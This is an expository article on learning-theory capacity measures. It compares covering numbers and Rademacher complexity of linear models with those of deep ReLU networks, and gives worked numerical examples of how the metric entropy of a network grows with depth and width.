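# Covering numbers of deep ReLU networks compared with linear models, and what capacity bounds say about generalisation as depth grows

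## Hypothesis spaces and how their size is measured

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives one function from inputs to outputs. The model's hypothesis space, or function class, is the set of functions it can represent as its parameters vary within stated limits. Training picks one function from this set by comparing predictions with a finite list of examples.

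Researchers in statistical learning theory study how far a function's error on the training examples can be from its error on new ones. A standard result is that if the hypothesis space is small compared with the number of examples, the two errors are close for every function in the space, including whichever one training picks. A theorem of this kind is called a capacity bound.

Nearly every hypothesis space of interest is infinite, so its size can't be measured by counting its members. Mathematicians instead count how many functions are needed to approximate every member to within a chosen accuracy. *Entropy Methods in Statistics* (van der Vaart, 2009) traces the idea to Kolmogorov and Dudley in the 1960s. The count depends on how accuracy is measured, and much of the disagreement over how strongly depth enlarges a neural network's hypothesis space comes from that choice.

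### Linear models and ReLU networks

A linear model takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. Its d + 1 parameters are the weights w₁, …, w_d and the bias b. When d = 1, its graph is a straight line.

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ρ(t) = max{t, 0}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer computes several linear functions of the input and applies ρ to each result. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, except that the last layer does not apply ρ.

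Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, write this as a list of matrices and vectors (A₁, b₁), …, (A_L, b_L), which together represent the function

x ↦ A_L ρ( A_{L−1} ρ( … ρ(A₁x + b₁) … ) + b_{L−1} ) + b_L.

The depth L is the number of weight layers, or pairs in the list. The width W is the largest number of units in any layer, including the input and output layers. The weight bound B is the largest absolute value that any weight or bias may take. When L = 1, the formula contains no ρ, so a linear model is a ReLU network of depth one.

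A layer with k inputs and k′ outputs has k′(k + 1) parameters. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has depth 3, width 50 and n = 550 + 2,550 + 51 = 3,151 parameters. The linear model on the same inputs has 11. When all layers of a network of depth L have about W units, n is about W²L.

Different parameter settings can represent the same function. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a hidden unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the function unchanged, because ρ(2t) = 2ρ(t). Capacity depends on the set of functions, and the set of parameter settings can be a misleading substitute for it.

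### The generalisation gap

Training starts from a sample S of m examples, each an input x with its correct label y, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution P. A loss scores each prediction from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The error of a function f on new data, err(f), is its average loss over P, and err_S(f) is its average loss over S. The generalisation gap is err(f) − err_S(f).

For one function that somebody fixes before seeing any data, the gap is easy to control. The training error is then an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, gives

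Pr( |err_S(f) − err(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

With 10,000 examples the two errors lie within 0.014 of each other with probability at least 95%.

This does not carry over to the function that training produces, because that function depends on the sample, so its losses on the training examples are no longer independent (Ma, 2022, *Lecture Notes for Machine Learning Theory (CS229M/STATS214)*). The usual solution is to prove that the training and population errors are close for every function in the class at once, including whichever one training picks. This guarantee is called uniform convergence.

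Suppose first that the class has K functions. For each of them, the probability of an unlucky sample, one on which the errors differ by t or more, is at most 2 exp(−2mt²). The probability that the sample is unlucky for at least one function is no larger than the sum of the K separate probabilities. This step is the union bound, and it gives 2K exp(−2mt²). Set that equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for t:

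t = √( (ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most t. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, t is 0.023 for a class of a thousand functions and 0.030 for a class of a million. The bound grows by less than a third because it depends on the number of functions, K, only through its logarithm.

The same guarantee bounds the true error of the trained function. If f̂ has the lowest training error in the class and f* the lowest true error, then err(f̂) ≤ err_S(f̂) + t ≤ err_S(f*) + t ≤ err(f*) + 2t. Training on the sample therefore gives a true error at most 2t higher than choosing f* with knowledge of the distribution.

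For an infinite class, ln K is infinite, so the argument gives no finite bound. But the union bound is loose because it adds up the K probabilities as though no two functions ever failed on the same sample, whereas nearly identical functions fail on mostly the same samples.

### Covers and packings

To exploit this, fix a distance between functions. An ε-cover of a class F is a finite set of functions from F such that every member of F lies within ε of one of them. The covering number N(ε, F) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, and the metric entropy is its logarithm, ln N(ε, F). (Some texts allow the centres of a cover to lie outside F, which changes ε by a factor of two at most.)

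An ε-packing is a set of functions in F of which any two are more than ε apart, and the packing number M(ε, F) is the size of the largest one. The two numbers constrain each other:

M(2ε, F) ≤ N(ε, F) ≤ M(ε, F).

The left inequality holds because two functions more than 2ε apart cannot share a ball of radius ε. The right one holds because a largest packing is also a cover. If some function lay more than ε from all its members, adding that function would give a larger packing. People build covers to bound the entropy from above and packings to bound it from below. Without a lower bound from a packing, a large upper bound may only mean that the cover was inefficient.

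Now run the union bound over a cover. Let the distance between two functions be the largest difference between their outputs on any input, and suppose the loss changes by at most κ when the prediction changes by 1. For any f in the class there is a g in the cover within ε of it, and

|err_S(f) − err(f)| ≤ |err_S(f) − err_S(g)| + |err_S(g) − err(g)| + |err(g) − err(f)|.

The first and last terms are the price of rounding f to g, and each is at most κε. The middle term concerns a finite set of N(ε, F) functions. So with probability at least 1 − δ every function in F has a gap of at most

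2κε + √( (ln N(ε, F) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The functions f(x) = ax, with inputs between 0 and 1 and slope a between −1 and 1, are a simple example. Two such functions differ most at x = 1, by the difference of their slopes. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore covers a stretch of slopes of length 0.2, and it takes ten balls, centred at −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9, to cover the whole range. The covering number is 10 and the metric entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. *A Note on Metric Entropy* (Xiong, 2023) gives a general upper bound of 1/ε + 1 balls for this interval, which is 11 here. The packing number is 10 at radius 0.2 and 20 at radius 0.1, so the covering number lies between the two, as the inequalities require.

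If labels lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is half the absolute error, then κ = ½ and rounding adds exactly ε to the bound. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound at ε = 0.1 is 0.1 + 0.055 = 0.155. At ε = 0.01 the cover needs 100 functions and the bound falls to 0.01 + 0.064 = 0.074. At ε = 0.001 it needs 1,000, and the bound is again 0.074. At some point a finer cover stops improving the bound, but it hardly worsens it.

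The same thing happens with n parameters. Ma covers the parameters directly. If they lie in a ball of radius R, then (3R/ε)ⁿ balls of radius ε suffice, so the entropy is at most n ln(3R/ε). If κ is now the most the loss can change when the parameters move by a distance of 1, the gap is at most of order √(n ln(κRm)/m). We can choose ε small enough to make the rounding error negligible, because the entropy grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. The bound also depends on κ only through a logarithm, but κ can be enormous in a deep network because a small change in an early weight passes through every later layer.

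### Rademacher complexity

A bound of order √(n/m) depends almost entirely on the number of parameters, n. Ma gives the example of two linear classes with the same n, one with a limit on the ℓ1 norm of the weights and the other with a limit on the ℓ2 norm. The second class is larger, but parameter counting gives both the same bound.

Rademacher complexity is a finer measure. Draw m random signs σ₁, …, σ_m, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, and find how well the best function in the class matches them on the sample z₁, …, z_m. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average over the signs:

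Rad_S(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

Here "sup" means the largest value, or the least upper bound if no function attains a largest value. Averaging Rad_S(F) over samples gives the Rademacher complexity Rad_m(F). A class with one function has complexity 0, since a fixed function has zero correlation with random signs on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1, because it can match any random signs exactly.

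Complexity depends on the distribution as well as the class. In an extreme case from Ma, every draw from P gives the same point. Then any class with values between −1 and 1 has complexity at most 1/√m, however rich the class is at other points.

The link to the generalisation gap is the symmetrisation bound. Let F now be the set of losses, one function z ↦ loss for each member of the hypothesis space. Then

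E_S [ sup over f in F of ( err(f) − err_S(f) ) ] ≤ 2 Rad_m(F).

The proof introduces a second, imaginary sample z₁′, …, z_m′ from the same distribution. The true error of f is the expected value of its average on this second sample. Moving that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so the left side is at most the expected supremum of (1/m) Σᵢ (f(zᵢ′) − f(zᵢ)). Swapping zᵢ and zᵢ′ flips the sign of the i-th difference but leaves the expectation unchanged, because the two are drawn independently from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign σᵢ. Splitting the sum into its zᵢ′ and zᵢ parts then gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity.

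This bounds the average gap over many samples, but a practitioner has only one. Replacing a single example changes the largest gap by at most 1/m, and McDiarmid's inequality shows that such a quantity is likely to be near its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every function in F is at most 2 Rad_m(F) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). The bound also holds with the empirical complexity in place of Rad_m(F), which can in principle be computed from the sample, if the last term is tripled.

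For the slopes, the best match to the random signs is |Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ|/m, which averages at most √(Σᵢ xᵢ²)/m. This is about 0.018 when the inputs are spread evenly over the interval and m = 1,000. The halved loss halves the complexity (a general fact about losses that change slowly with the prediction), and the factor 2 in the symmetrisation bound doubles it back to 0.018. The bound is therefore 0.018 + 0.043 = 0.061, compared with 0.074 from the covers above, and it involves no rounding.

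### Dudley's integral

The Rademacher complexity of a class of deep networks can rarely be calculated directly, so researchers often bound it using covering numbers. Rad_S(F) depends only on the values each function takes on the sample, so each f can be treated as a list of m numbers. The natural distance between f and g is then their root-mean-square difference on the sample, √((1/m) Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²). In the rest of this argument, N(ε) is the covering number of F in this distance.

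For a finite set of K such lists, each with root-mean-square size at most r, Massart's lemma gives a Rademacher complexity of at most r√(2 ln K/m). Rounding every function to an ε-cover then yields, for functions with values between −1 and 1,

Rad_S(F) ≤ ε + √(2 ln N(ε)/m).

The first term is pessimistic because it allows for the rounding error lining up perfectly with the random signs, which is unlikely unless the class is extremely rich. Chaining remedies this by covering the rounding error as well, then the error of that second rounding, and so on.

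In detail, take covers at radii ε₁, ε₂, …, each half the one before. Write a function as its nearest centre in the first cover, plus the step from there to its nearest centre in the second, plus the next step, without end. A step into the j-th cover has size at most 3εⱼ, and there are at most N(εⱼ)² such steps, so by Massart's lemma it contributes at most 6εⱼ√(ln N(εⱼ)/m). Each contribution is 12 times the area of a rectangle under the curve √(ln N(ε)/m), and adding them up gives Dudley's integral:

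Rad_S(F) ≤ 12 ∫₀^∞ √( ln N(ε) / m ) dε.

If the curve rises too fast near ε = 0 the integral is infinite, and one stops the chain at a cut-off α:

Rad_S(F) ≤ 4α + 12 ∫_α^∞ √( ln N(ε) / m ) dε.

Kakade notes in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers* that Dudley's theorem uses root-mean-square covers, whereas the one-step bound in the same notes uses average-absolute-difference covers. Kakade also notes that the theorem does not limit the range of the functions.

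The gain from chaining depends on how fast the entropy grows as ε shrinks. If it grows like C ln(1/ε), as for a class with about C parameters, Dudley's integral is of order √(C/m), which improves on one-step rounding by a logarithmic factor. If the entropy grows like C/ε², which is typical when the size of the weights is limited, one-step rounding gives only (C/m)^(1/4), while chaining with a cut-off gives √(C/m) times a logarithm of m. In this case, halving the one-step bound takes sixteen times as many examples, and halving the chaining bound takes a little over four times as many.

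### Why the distance matters

Three distances between functions are in common use: the largest difference over all inputs, an average difference over the distribution P, and an average difference over the sample. At ε = 0.1, covering the slopes takes 10 functions under the largest difference. It takes 6 under the root-mean-square difference over evenly spread inputs, because lines through the origin differ little near zero, and 2 on a sample with only the inputs 0.1 and 0.2.

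The differences can be far greater. Consider the classifiers that output 1 when x is at least some threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two with different thresholds give different outputs for some input, so their largest difference is 1 and no finite cover exists for any ε below 1. Yet their average absolute difference over evenly spread inputs is the distance between the thresholds, and five classifiers cover the class at ε = 0.1. On a sample of m points, the class produces at most m + 1 different labellings. Its VC-dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, is 1. For classification, *Empirical Covering Number Bounds* (Szepesvári and Chandak, 2023) accordingly uses covers in the average absolute difference.

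The largest difference is never smaller than either average, so a cover in that distance is also a cover in the other two. An upper bound on entropy in the largest difference therefore gives a valid, though perhaps very loose, bound on the gap, but a lower bound on that entropy implies nothing about the gap.

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) constructs a class of functions from an infinite sequence of bumps on the interval from 0 to 1. The j-th bump lies between 1 − 2⁻ʲ and 1 − 2⁻ʲ⁻¹, so the bumps get narrower and never overlap. Their heights a₁, a₂, … shrink towards zero, and each bump by itself is one function in the class.

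Any input lies under at most one bump. The largest correlation between a bump and the random signs is at most the square root of the sum of squared correlations over all bumps, and each example contributes to at most one term of that sum. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most a₁/√m on every sample, where a₁ is the largest height, no matter how slowly the heights shrink.

Measured by their largest difference, though, two bumps are as far apart as the height of the taller one. If the heights fall very slowly, like 1/ln ln j, then about exp(exp(1/ε)) of the functions are more than ε apart, so the metric entropy is at least of order exp(1/ε). At ε = 0.1 that is about 22,000, compared with 2.3 for the slopes. Heights that fall even more slowly would increase the entropy without limit while leaving the Rademacher bound unchanged.

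Dudley's integral is consistent with this because it measures distance on the sample. Suppose the tallest bump has height 1. A bump whose root-mean-square size on the sample exceeds 0.1 has more than a hundredth of the sample points under it, and since bumps do not overlap, at most 99 can be this large. The rest are within 0.1 of the zero function. So 100 functions cover the class to within 0.1 on any sample, and the entropy at that scale is at most ln 100, or about 4.6.

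More generally, in the root-mean-square distance on the sample, a small Rademacher complexity implies a small entropy. Nakhleh and Nowak use an inequality of this type, Sudakov's minoration, which bounds the entropy by a constant times m Rad²/ε² as long as ε is not too small. The Rademacher complexity can be small while the entropy is large only when the distance depends on inputs outside the sample.

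The best choice of distance depends on the purpose. Reconstructing an unknown function accurately at every input requires finding the right bump, however narrow, so the large entropy reflects a real difficulty. But a bump that almost no example touches has almost no effect on the gap between training and test error. Ou and Bölcskei prove their bounds for deep ReLU networks in a family of distances over the input cube, from the average absolute difference to the largest one. The averages reduce the influence of narrow bumps, though they weight all parts of the cube equally, whereas real data may occupy only a small part of it.

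## How large a linear model is

The size of a linear model can be measured by how many coefficients it has or by how large those coefficients may be. Each measure leads to a generalisation bound, and for the same model one bound can be more than a thousand times the other.

### Counting coefficients

A linear class with n coefficients contains the functions

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_nφ_n(x),

where the features φ₁, …, φ_n are fixed functions of the input. If the features are the d inputs and the constant 1, this is the linear model from before, with n = d + 1. If they are powers of a single input, the class consists of polynomials. "Linear" refers to the weights, and the graph can be as curved as the features allow.

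Here we consider only the functions whose outputs stay between −M and M, and we measure the distance between two functions by the largest difference between their outputs over all inputs. If no feature is redundant, the largest absolute output behaves like a length on the space of the n coefficients, so these functions form an n-dimensional ball of radius M. The ball may not be round, but enlarging it by a factor r still multiplies its volume by rⁿ.

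If N balls of radius ε cover the class, their total volume is at least that of the class, so N is at least (M/ε)ⁿ. For a bound in the other direction, take a largest ε-packing and put a ball of radius ε/2 around each member. These balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius M + ε/2, so there are at most (1 + 2M/ε)ⁿ of them. A largest packing is also a cover, which gives

n ln(M/ε) ≤ ln N(ε, F) ≤ n ln(1 + 2M/ε).

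For the slopes between −1 and 1 at ε = 0.1, this puts the covering number between 10 and 21, and the true value is 10.

The upper bound also holds for the root-mean-square difference on a sample, but the lower bound can fail there. If the examples' feature vectors all lie in a subspace of dimension k, k replaces n.

The Rademacher complexity follows from similar geometry. On a sample of m examples, each function is a list of m numbers, and all these lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most n. Only the part of the random sign vector that lies in this subspace can correlate with any of them. Each direction of the subspace contributes 1 to the average squared length of that part, so its average length is at most √n. A list of m outputs with root-mean-square size at most M has length at most M√m. Multiplying the two lengths and dividing by m gives

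Rad_S(F) ≤ M √(n/m).

Dudley's integral, applied to the covers above, gives the same expression with a constant of about 16 in front.

### Half-spaces

For classification, the linear class contains the functions that output 1 on a half-space, where w·x + b ≥ 0, and 0 elsewhere. In d dimensions, this class has VC-dimension d + 1, which equals its number of parameters.

A linear classifier can produce every labelling of the d + 1 points consisting of the origin and the d points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Suppose the origin should get label y₀ and the i-th of the other points label yᵢ. If b = y₀ − ½ and wᵢ = yᵢ − y₀, then w·x + b equals the desired label minus ½ at each of these points, which is positive exactly when the label is 1. UC San Diego's *Math 281C Homework 3 Solutions* uses the same weights up to a change of sign.

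Half-spaces cannot produce every labelling of d + 2 points. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove this with Radon's lemma, by which any such set splits into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The conditions Σαᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σαᵢ = 0 give d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution α₁, …, α_{d+2} that is not all zero. Points with positive α form one group and the rest form the other. The positive and negative α's have the same total size, and dividing by that total gives a weighted average of the points in each group. The two averages are the same point because Σαᵢxᵢ = 0. A half-space that contained one group and excluded the other would have to both contain and exclude that point.

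### Shallow networks with n parameters

A shallow network has one hidden layer, so its depth is 2. With W hidden ReLU units, d inputs and one output, it computes Σⱼ aⱼ ρ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c and has n = W(d + 2) + 1 parameters. The class of these networks has metric entropy on a sample close to that of a linear class with n coefficients, even when the weights are unlimited.

Each hidden unit is switched on in a half-space. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC-dimension v can label m ≥ v points in at most (em/v)^v ways, where e ≈ 2.718. One unit therefore has at most (em/(d + 1))^(d+1) on-off patterns on the sample, and W units together have at most the W-th power of that. Once the pattern is fixed, ρ either keeps or deletes its argument at each example. The output is then linear in the products aⱼwⱼ and aⱼbⱼ and in c, which are W(d + 1) + 1 numbers, fewer than n. So on the sample the network class lies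 inside a union of linear classes. Covering each of them separately gives

ln N(ε, F) ≤ W(d + 1) ln(em/(d + 1)) + n ln(1 + 2M/ε).

With 10 inputs and 50 hidden units, n is 601. For m = 10,000, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 6,100, compared with 1,800 for a linear class with 601 coefficients. The part of the bound that accounts for where the units switch on grows only with the logarithm of m.

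The entropy cannot be much lower than this in general. Fixing the weights inside ρ gives a linear class with W + 1 coefficients, or about n/(d + 2). On a well-chosen sample, the outputs of this class at W + 1 points can take any values between −M and M.

*Lifting the Veil* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this result to study reinforcement learning. It bounds the entropy of linear classes, and of shallow networks with certain activation functions, by a constant times n ln(M/ε), where distance is the average absolute difference on any sample. Its bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer has an additional factor of the logarithm of the width, where the result above has the logarithm of m.

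### Limiting the size of the weights

Now allow any number of features and limit the weights instead. Let the weight vector have Euclidean length ‖w‖ ≤ R and every input have length ‖x‖ ≤ X, with any bias treated as the weight of a constant input. A dot product with a vector of limited length is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so

sup over ‖w‖ ≤ R of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ w·xᵢ = (R/m) ‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖.

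The average length of Σᵢσᵢxᵢ is at most the square root of its average squared length. The squared length is the sum of the terms ‖xᵢ‖² and of cross terms σᵢσⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ. The cross terms average to zero because the signs are independent, which leaves at most mX². Hence

Rad_S(F) ≤ RX/√m.

The proof does not depend on the dimension, so the bound holds even with infinitely many features. The bound is also nearly exact, since Khintchine's inequality shows that the complexity is at least RX/√(2m) when every input has length X.

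*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) treats this rate as the benchmark for neural networks with bounded weights. Applying a ReLU to the linear model's output does not change the rate.

This is consistent with the VC-dimension of d + 1, which applies when only the sign of the output matters. In that case, as *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains, no algorithm can learn half-spaces to error ε in general from many fewer than d/ε examples. A weight limit has an effect only if the size of the output matters too, for example if a classifier must output at least +1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones. Suppose k points allow every labelling under this stricter rule. Then for every choice of signs σᵢ, some w with ‖w‖ ≤ R satisfies σᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 at all k points. Adding these inequalities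 gives k ≤ R‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖. If every input has length at most X, squaring and averaging over the signs gives k² ≤ R²kX². So k is at most R²X², which replaces d + 1 as the limit.

Whether two weight vectors are equally large depends on the norm. *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, proves bounds for a family of norms and recovers RX/√m in the Euclidean case. If instead the absolute weights sum to at most R₁ and no input coordinate exceeds X_∞ in absolute value, the bound is R₁X_∞√(2 ln(2d)/m), which depends slightly on the dimension d.

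For a linear model with 100,000 inputs, all equal to ±1, and 50 nonzero weights, also ±1, the Euclidean bound is 7.1 × 316/√m ≈ 2,240/√m, and the bound from the sum of absolute weights is 247/√m. If each example has only 100 nonzero inputs, the Euclidean bound drops to 71/√m and the other stays at 247/√m.

### Maurey's sampling argument

Limiting the size of the weights also gives a linear model a small cover. *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes* (Zhang, 2002) compares two ways to construct one. The first uses a lemma of Bernard Maurey, which approximates a function by an average of a few randomly chosen simple functions. The second uses the theory of online learning.

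Let vⱼ be the list of values that the j-th input coordinate takes on the m examples, and let cⱼ be the root-mean-square size of vⱼ. A linear function with weights w of length at most R has outputs Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ on the sample. The squares cⱼ² add up to the average squared length of the inputs, which is at most X², so Σⱼ |wⱼ|cⱼ ≤ RX by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Suppose we choose an input j at random with probability |wⱼ|cⱼ/(RX) and return the list RX·vⱼ/cⱼ with the sign of wⱼ, or the zero list with the remaining probability. The expected result is exactly Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, and every result has a root-mean-square size of at most RX. The average of k independent draws therefore has a mean squared error of at most R²X²/k. At least one outcome has an error no larger than this mean, so the average of some k lists lies within RX/√k of the function.

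To reach accuracy ε it is enough to take k = R²X²/ε², rounded up. Each draw has at most 2d + 1 possible results, so there are at most (2d + 1)ᵏ combinations, and they form a cover with

ln N(ε, F) ≤ ⌈R²X²/ε²⌉ ln(2d + 1).

The logarithm of the covering number is of order R²X² ln(d)/ε². The centres may have weights longer than R and so lie outside the class. Replacing them with centres inside the class at most doubles ε.

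The logarithm of d comes from the method of proof. Kakade and colleagues remove it using the Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs with independent draws from a normal distribution and is also at most RX/√m for this class. Sudakov's minoration turns that bound into an entropy of at most a constant times R²X²/ε². Kakade and colleagues also point out that, when the sum of the weights' absolute values is limited, applying Dudley's integral to Zhang's covers gives a bound with extra logarithms of m compared with their direct proof. Maurey's argument remains useful because it constructs the cover explicitly. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) extends the argument from weight vectors to the weight matrices of a network.

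### Which bound is smaller

If a class has both a limit M on its outputs and a limit R on its weights, both bounds apply. The dimension bound is M√n/√m and the norm bound is RX/√m, so the dimension bound is smaller when M√n < RX.

The dimension bound is far smaller for polynomials of degree 10 on the interval from −1 to 1, which have 11 coefficients. With outputs between −1 and 1 and m = 10,000 examples, it is √11/100 ≈ 0.033.

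The tenth Chebyshev polynomial, 512x¹⁰ − 1280x⁸ + 1120x⁶ − 400x⁴ + 50x² − 1, belongs to this class because its outputs also stay between −1 and 1. Its coefficient vector has length 1,821, so R must be at least that large. The feature vector (1, x, …, x¹⁰) has length √11 at x = 1. The norm bound is therefore about 60, which is too large to be useful for functions whose outputs never exceed 1.

The large norm comes mostly from the choice of features. With the first eleven Chebyshev polynomials as features instead of powers of x, the same functions have coefficient vectors of length at most √2, and the norm bound falls to 0.047. The dimension bound does not change. Changing a linear model's features can therefore greatly change its norm even if the set of functions stays the same.

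Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an example where the norm bound is smaller. A classifier decides whether a short document is about sports, and its inputs record which dictionary words occur in it. English has more than 100,000 words, so we set n = 100,000. If a document contains at most 100 different words, X² is at most 100. A few dozen words with moderate weights should be enough for reasonable accuracy, so R² can also be below 100.

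The product R²X² is then at most 10,000. With a million documents, and ignoring constants, the norm bound is 0.10 and the dimension bound is 0.32. Lowering the dimension bound to 0.10 would take ten million documents, or twenty million if the dictionary doubled in size. The larger dictionary would not change the norm bound as long as documents stay short. However, limiting the weights may exclude the most accurate classifier.

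The comparison of covering numbers for this class depends on ε. Its outputs can be as large as RX = 100, so the volume bound applies with M = 100.

| Accuracy ε | Entropy bound from sampling | Entropy bound from volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122,000 | 530,000 |
| 0.5 | 488,000 | 599,000 |
| 0.1 | 12,200,000 | 760,000 |

The sampling cover is smaller than the volume cover when ε is above about 0.45, and larger when ε is below that. This is because the logarithm of the sampling cover's size grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, while that of the volume cover grows only like ln(1/ε).

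Some classes are much smaller than either bound suggests. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2012) notes that both bounds are tight for some distributions, but that learning takes far fewer examples than the norm bound implies when the data has a large average norm and lies in a low-dimensional subspace. It also tightly characterises large-margin learning for a rich class of distributions.

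The two proofs above can also be combined. Split the inputs into the k directions in which the sample varies most and the remaining directions. Apply the dimension argument to the k directions and the norm argument to the rest. If X′ is the root-mean-square length of what remains of the inputs, then

Rad_S(F) ≤ (M√k + RX′)/√m.

Suppose M = R = 1 and the inputs have 100,010 coordinates. Ten of these together have length 300, and the rest together have length 2. With 10,000 examples, the dimension bound is 3.2 and the norm bound is 3.0. Both are useless because outputs are at most 1. The combined bound with k = 10 is 0.05.

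Calling a network class "as large as a linear model" is ambiguous unless the linear model is specified. An entropy of order n log(M/ε) matches a linear model with n coefficients. For the network with 3,151 parameters described earlier, that would be a model with 3,151 fixed features, far more than the ordinary linear model on the same inputs has. A Rademacher complexity of order RX/√m matches a linear model with weight norm R and any number of inputs, even infinitely many.

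## Covering a deep ReLU network by rounding its weights

Covering a model's parameters also covers its functions, but for a deep network the cover has to be very fine, because later layers can magnify small changes in the weights. Ou and Bölcskei work out how precise the weights have to be, round every weight to that precision and count the networks that remain. Earlier researchers had built covers this way for particular settings. Ou and Bölcskei add a lower bound, which shows that the entropy grows with width and depth as the rounding cover suggests.

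The class contains every ReLU network with one output, depth at most L, width at most W and weight bound B, where B is at least 1. Each input coordinate is between 0 and 1.

### How an error spreads through the layers

Take two networks of the same shape whose corresponding weights and biases differ by at most δ. Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, prove that on any input in the cube their outputs differ by at most

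L (W+1)^L B^(L−1) δ.

The proof first bounds how large the activations in each layer can get, then bounds how much rounding the weights can change them.

In the first layer, each unit adds up at most W inputs of size at most 1, multiplied by weights of size at most B, and adds a bias of size at most B. The result is at most (W+1)B in absolute value. Applying ρ never increases an absolute value, so each later layer multiplies the largest absolute value by at most (W+1)B. After k layers, no number exceeds ((W+1)B)^k in absolute value.

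Now let D_k be the largest difference between the two networks after layer k, before ρ. In the first layer D₁ is at most (W+1)δ, and afterwards

D_k ≤ Wδ((W+1)B)^(k−1) + δ + WB·D_{k−1}.

The first term comes from applying different weights to the same layer inputs, and δ accounts for the difference in the bias. The last term is the error from earlier layers, which ρ cannot increase but the weights can multiply by up to WB.

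Suppose D_{k−1} is at most (k−1)(W+1)^(k−1) B^(k−2) δ. Substituting this gives

D_k ≤ ( kW(W+1)^(k−1) B^(k−1) + 1 ) δ ≤ k(W+1)^k B^(k−1) δ,

and setting k = L completes the proof. The factor L is there because new errors enter at every layer, and the powers of W + 1 and B are there because later layers can magnify them.

In the worst case, the lemma's bound is nearly exact. If a network has W inputs, all equal to 1, and all weights equal B with zero biases, its output is (WB)^L. Lowering every weight by a small δ reduces the output by about L W^L B^(L−1) δ. For W = 50 and L = 3, the lemma's bound is 6% larger than this. In most networks, weights of opposite sign would cancel much of the error, but a cover has to work for every network in the class.

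### Rounding and counting

Fix a whole number b and round every weight and bias towards zero, to a multiple of 2^(−b). Each one moves by less than 2^(−b) and stays between −B and B, so the rounded network still belongs to the class. By the lemma, the output moves by at most ε if

b = ⌈ log₂( L(W+1)^L B^(L−1) / ε ) ⌉.

The rounded networks therefore form an ε-cover when distance is the largest difference over the cube, and so also when it is any average difference, including the average over a sample.

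It remains to count them. The grid between −B and B has at most 2^(b+1)B + 1 values. A network in the class has at most LW(W+1) parameters, and there are at most LW^(L+1) ways to choose its depth and the widths of its layers. The choice of shape adds little, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of rounded networks is at most 5W²L times the logarithm of the number of grid values. Substituting b and simplifying gives, for ε below 1/2,

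ln N(ε, F) ≤ C W²L ln( (W+1)^L B^L / ε ),

where C can be 30. When the layers have about equal width, n is about W²L, and the right-hand side is C times

n ln(1/ε) + nL ln((W+1)B).

The first term counts the bits needed to write down n numbers to accuracy ε. A linear class with n coefficients and outputs of order 1 has an entropy of this order. The second term counts the extra bits needed because layers can magnify rounding errors. Each layer can multiply an error by (W+1)B, so each weight needs about log₂((W+1)B) more bits per layer.

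Doubling the depth L at a fixed width doubles the number of weights and roughly doubles the precision each weight needs, so the second term roughly quadruples. The required precision grows only logarithmically with width.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction, Dudley's integral turns this covering bound into a bound on the generalisation gap of order √(nL ln((W+1)B)/m). The corresponding bound for a linear class with n coefficients is of order √(n/m).

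### One network in numbers

The network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and 3,151 parameters has W = 50 and L = 3. Let B = 1 and ε = 0.1. The factor in the lemma is 3 × 51³ = 397,953, so rounding may change each weight by at most 0.1/397,953, or about 0.00000025. The smallest b that achieves this is 22. The grid then has 8,388,609 values between −1 and 1, which is 2²³ + 1, so specifying one of them takes 23 bits if we ignore the extra value.

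The whole network takes 3,151 × 23 = 72,473 bits, about nine kilobytes. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a metric entropy of at most about 50,200. The general formula with C = 30 gives 4.6 million bits for the same network, about 63 times as many, because its derivation rounds up at every step to keep the expression short.

A more careful lemma saves only 3 of the 23 bits. Tracking the actual widths, including the first layer's 10 inputs, lowers the factor from 397,953 to 82,601, and rounding to the nearest grid point instead of towards zero halves the error.

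The table shows this network with added hidden layers of 50 units and the same B and ε. The first row is the linear model on the same 10 inputs.

| Depth L | Parameters n | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 88 |
| 3 | 3,151 | 23 | 72,473 |
| 4 | 5,701 | 30 | 171,030 |
| 10 | 21,001 | 65 | 1,365,065 |
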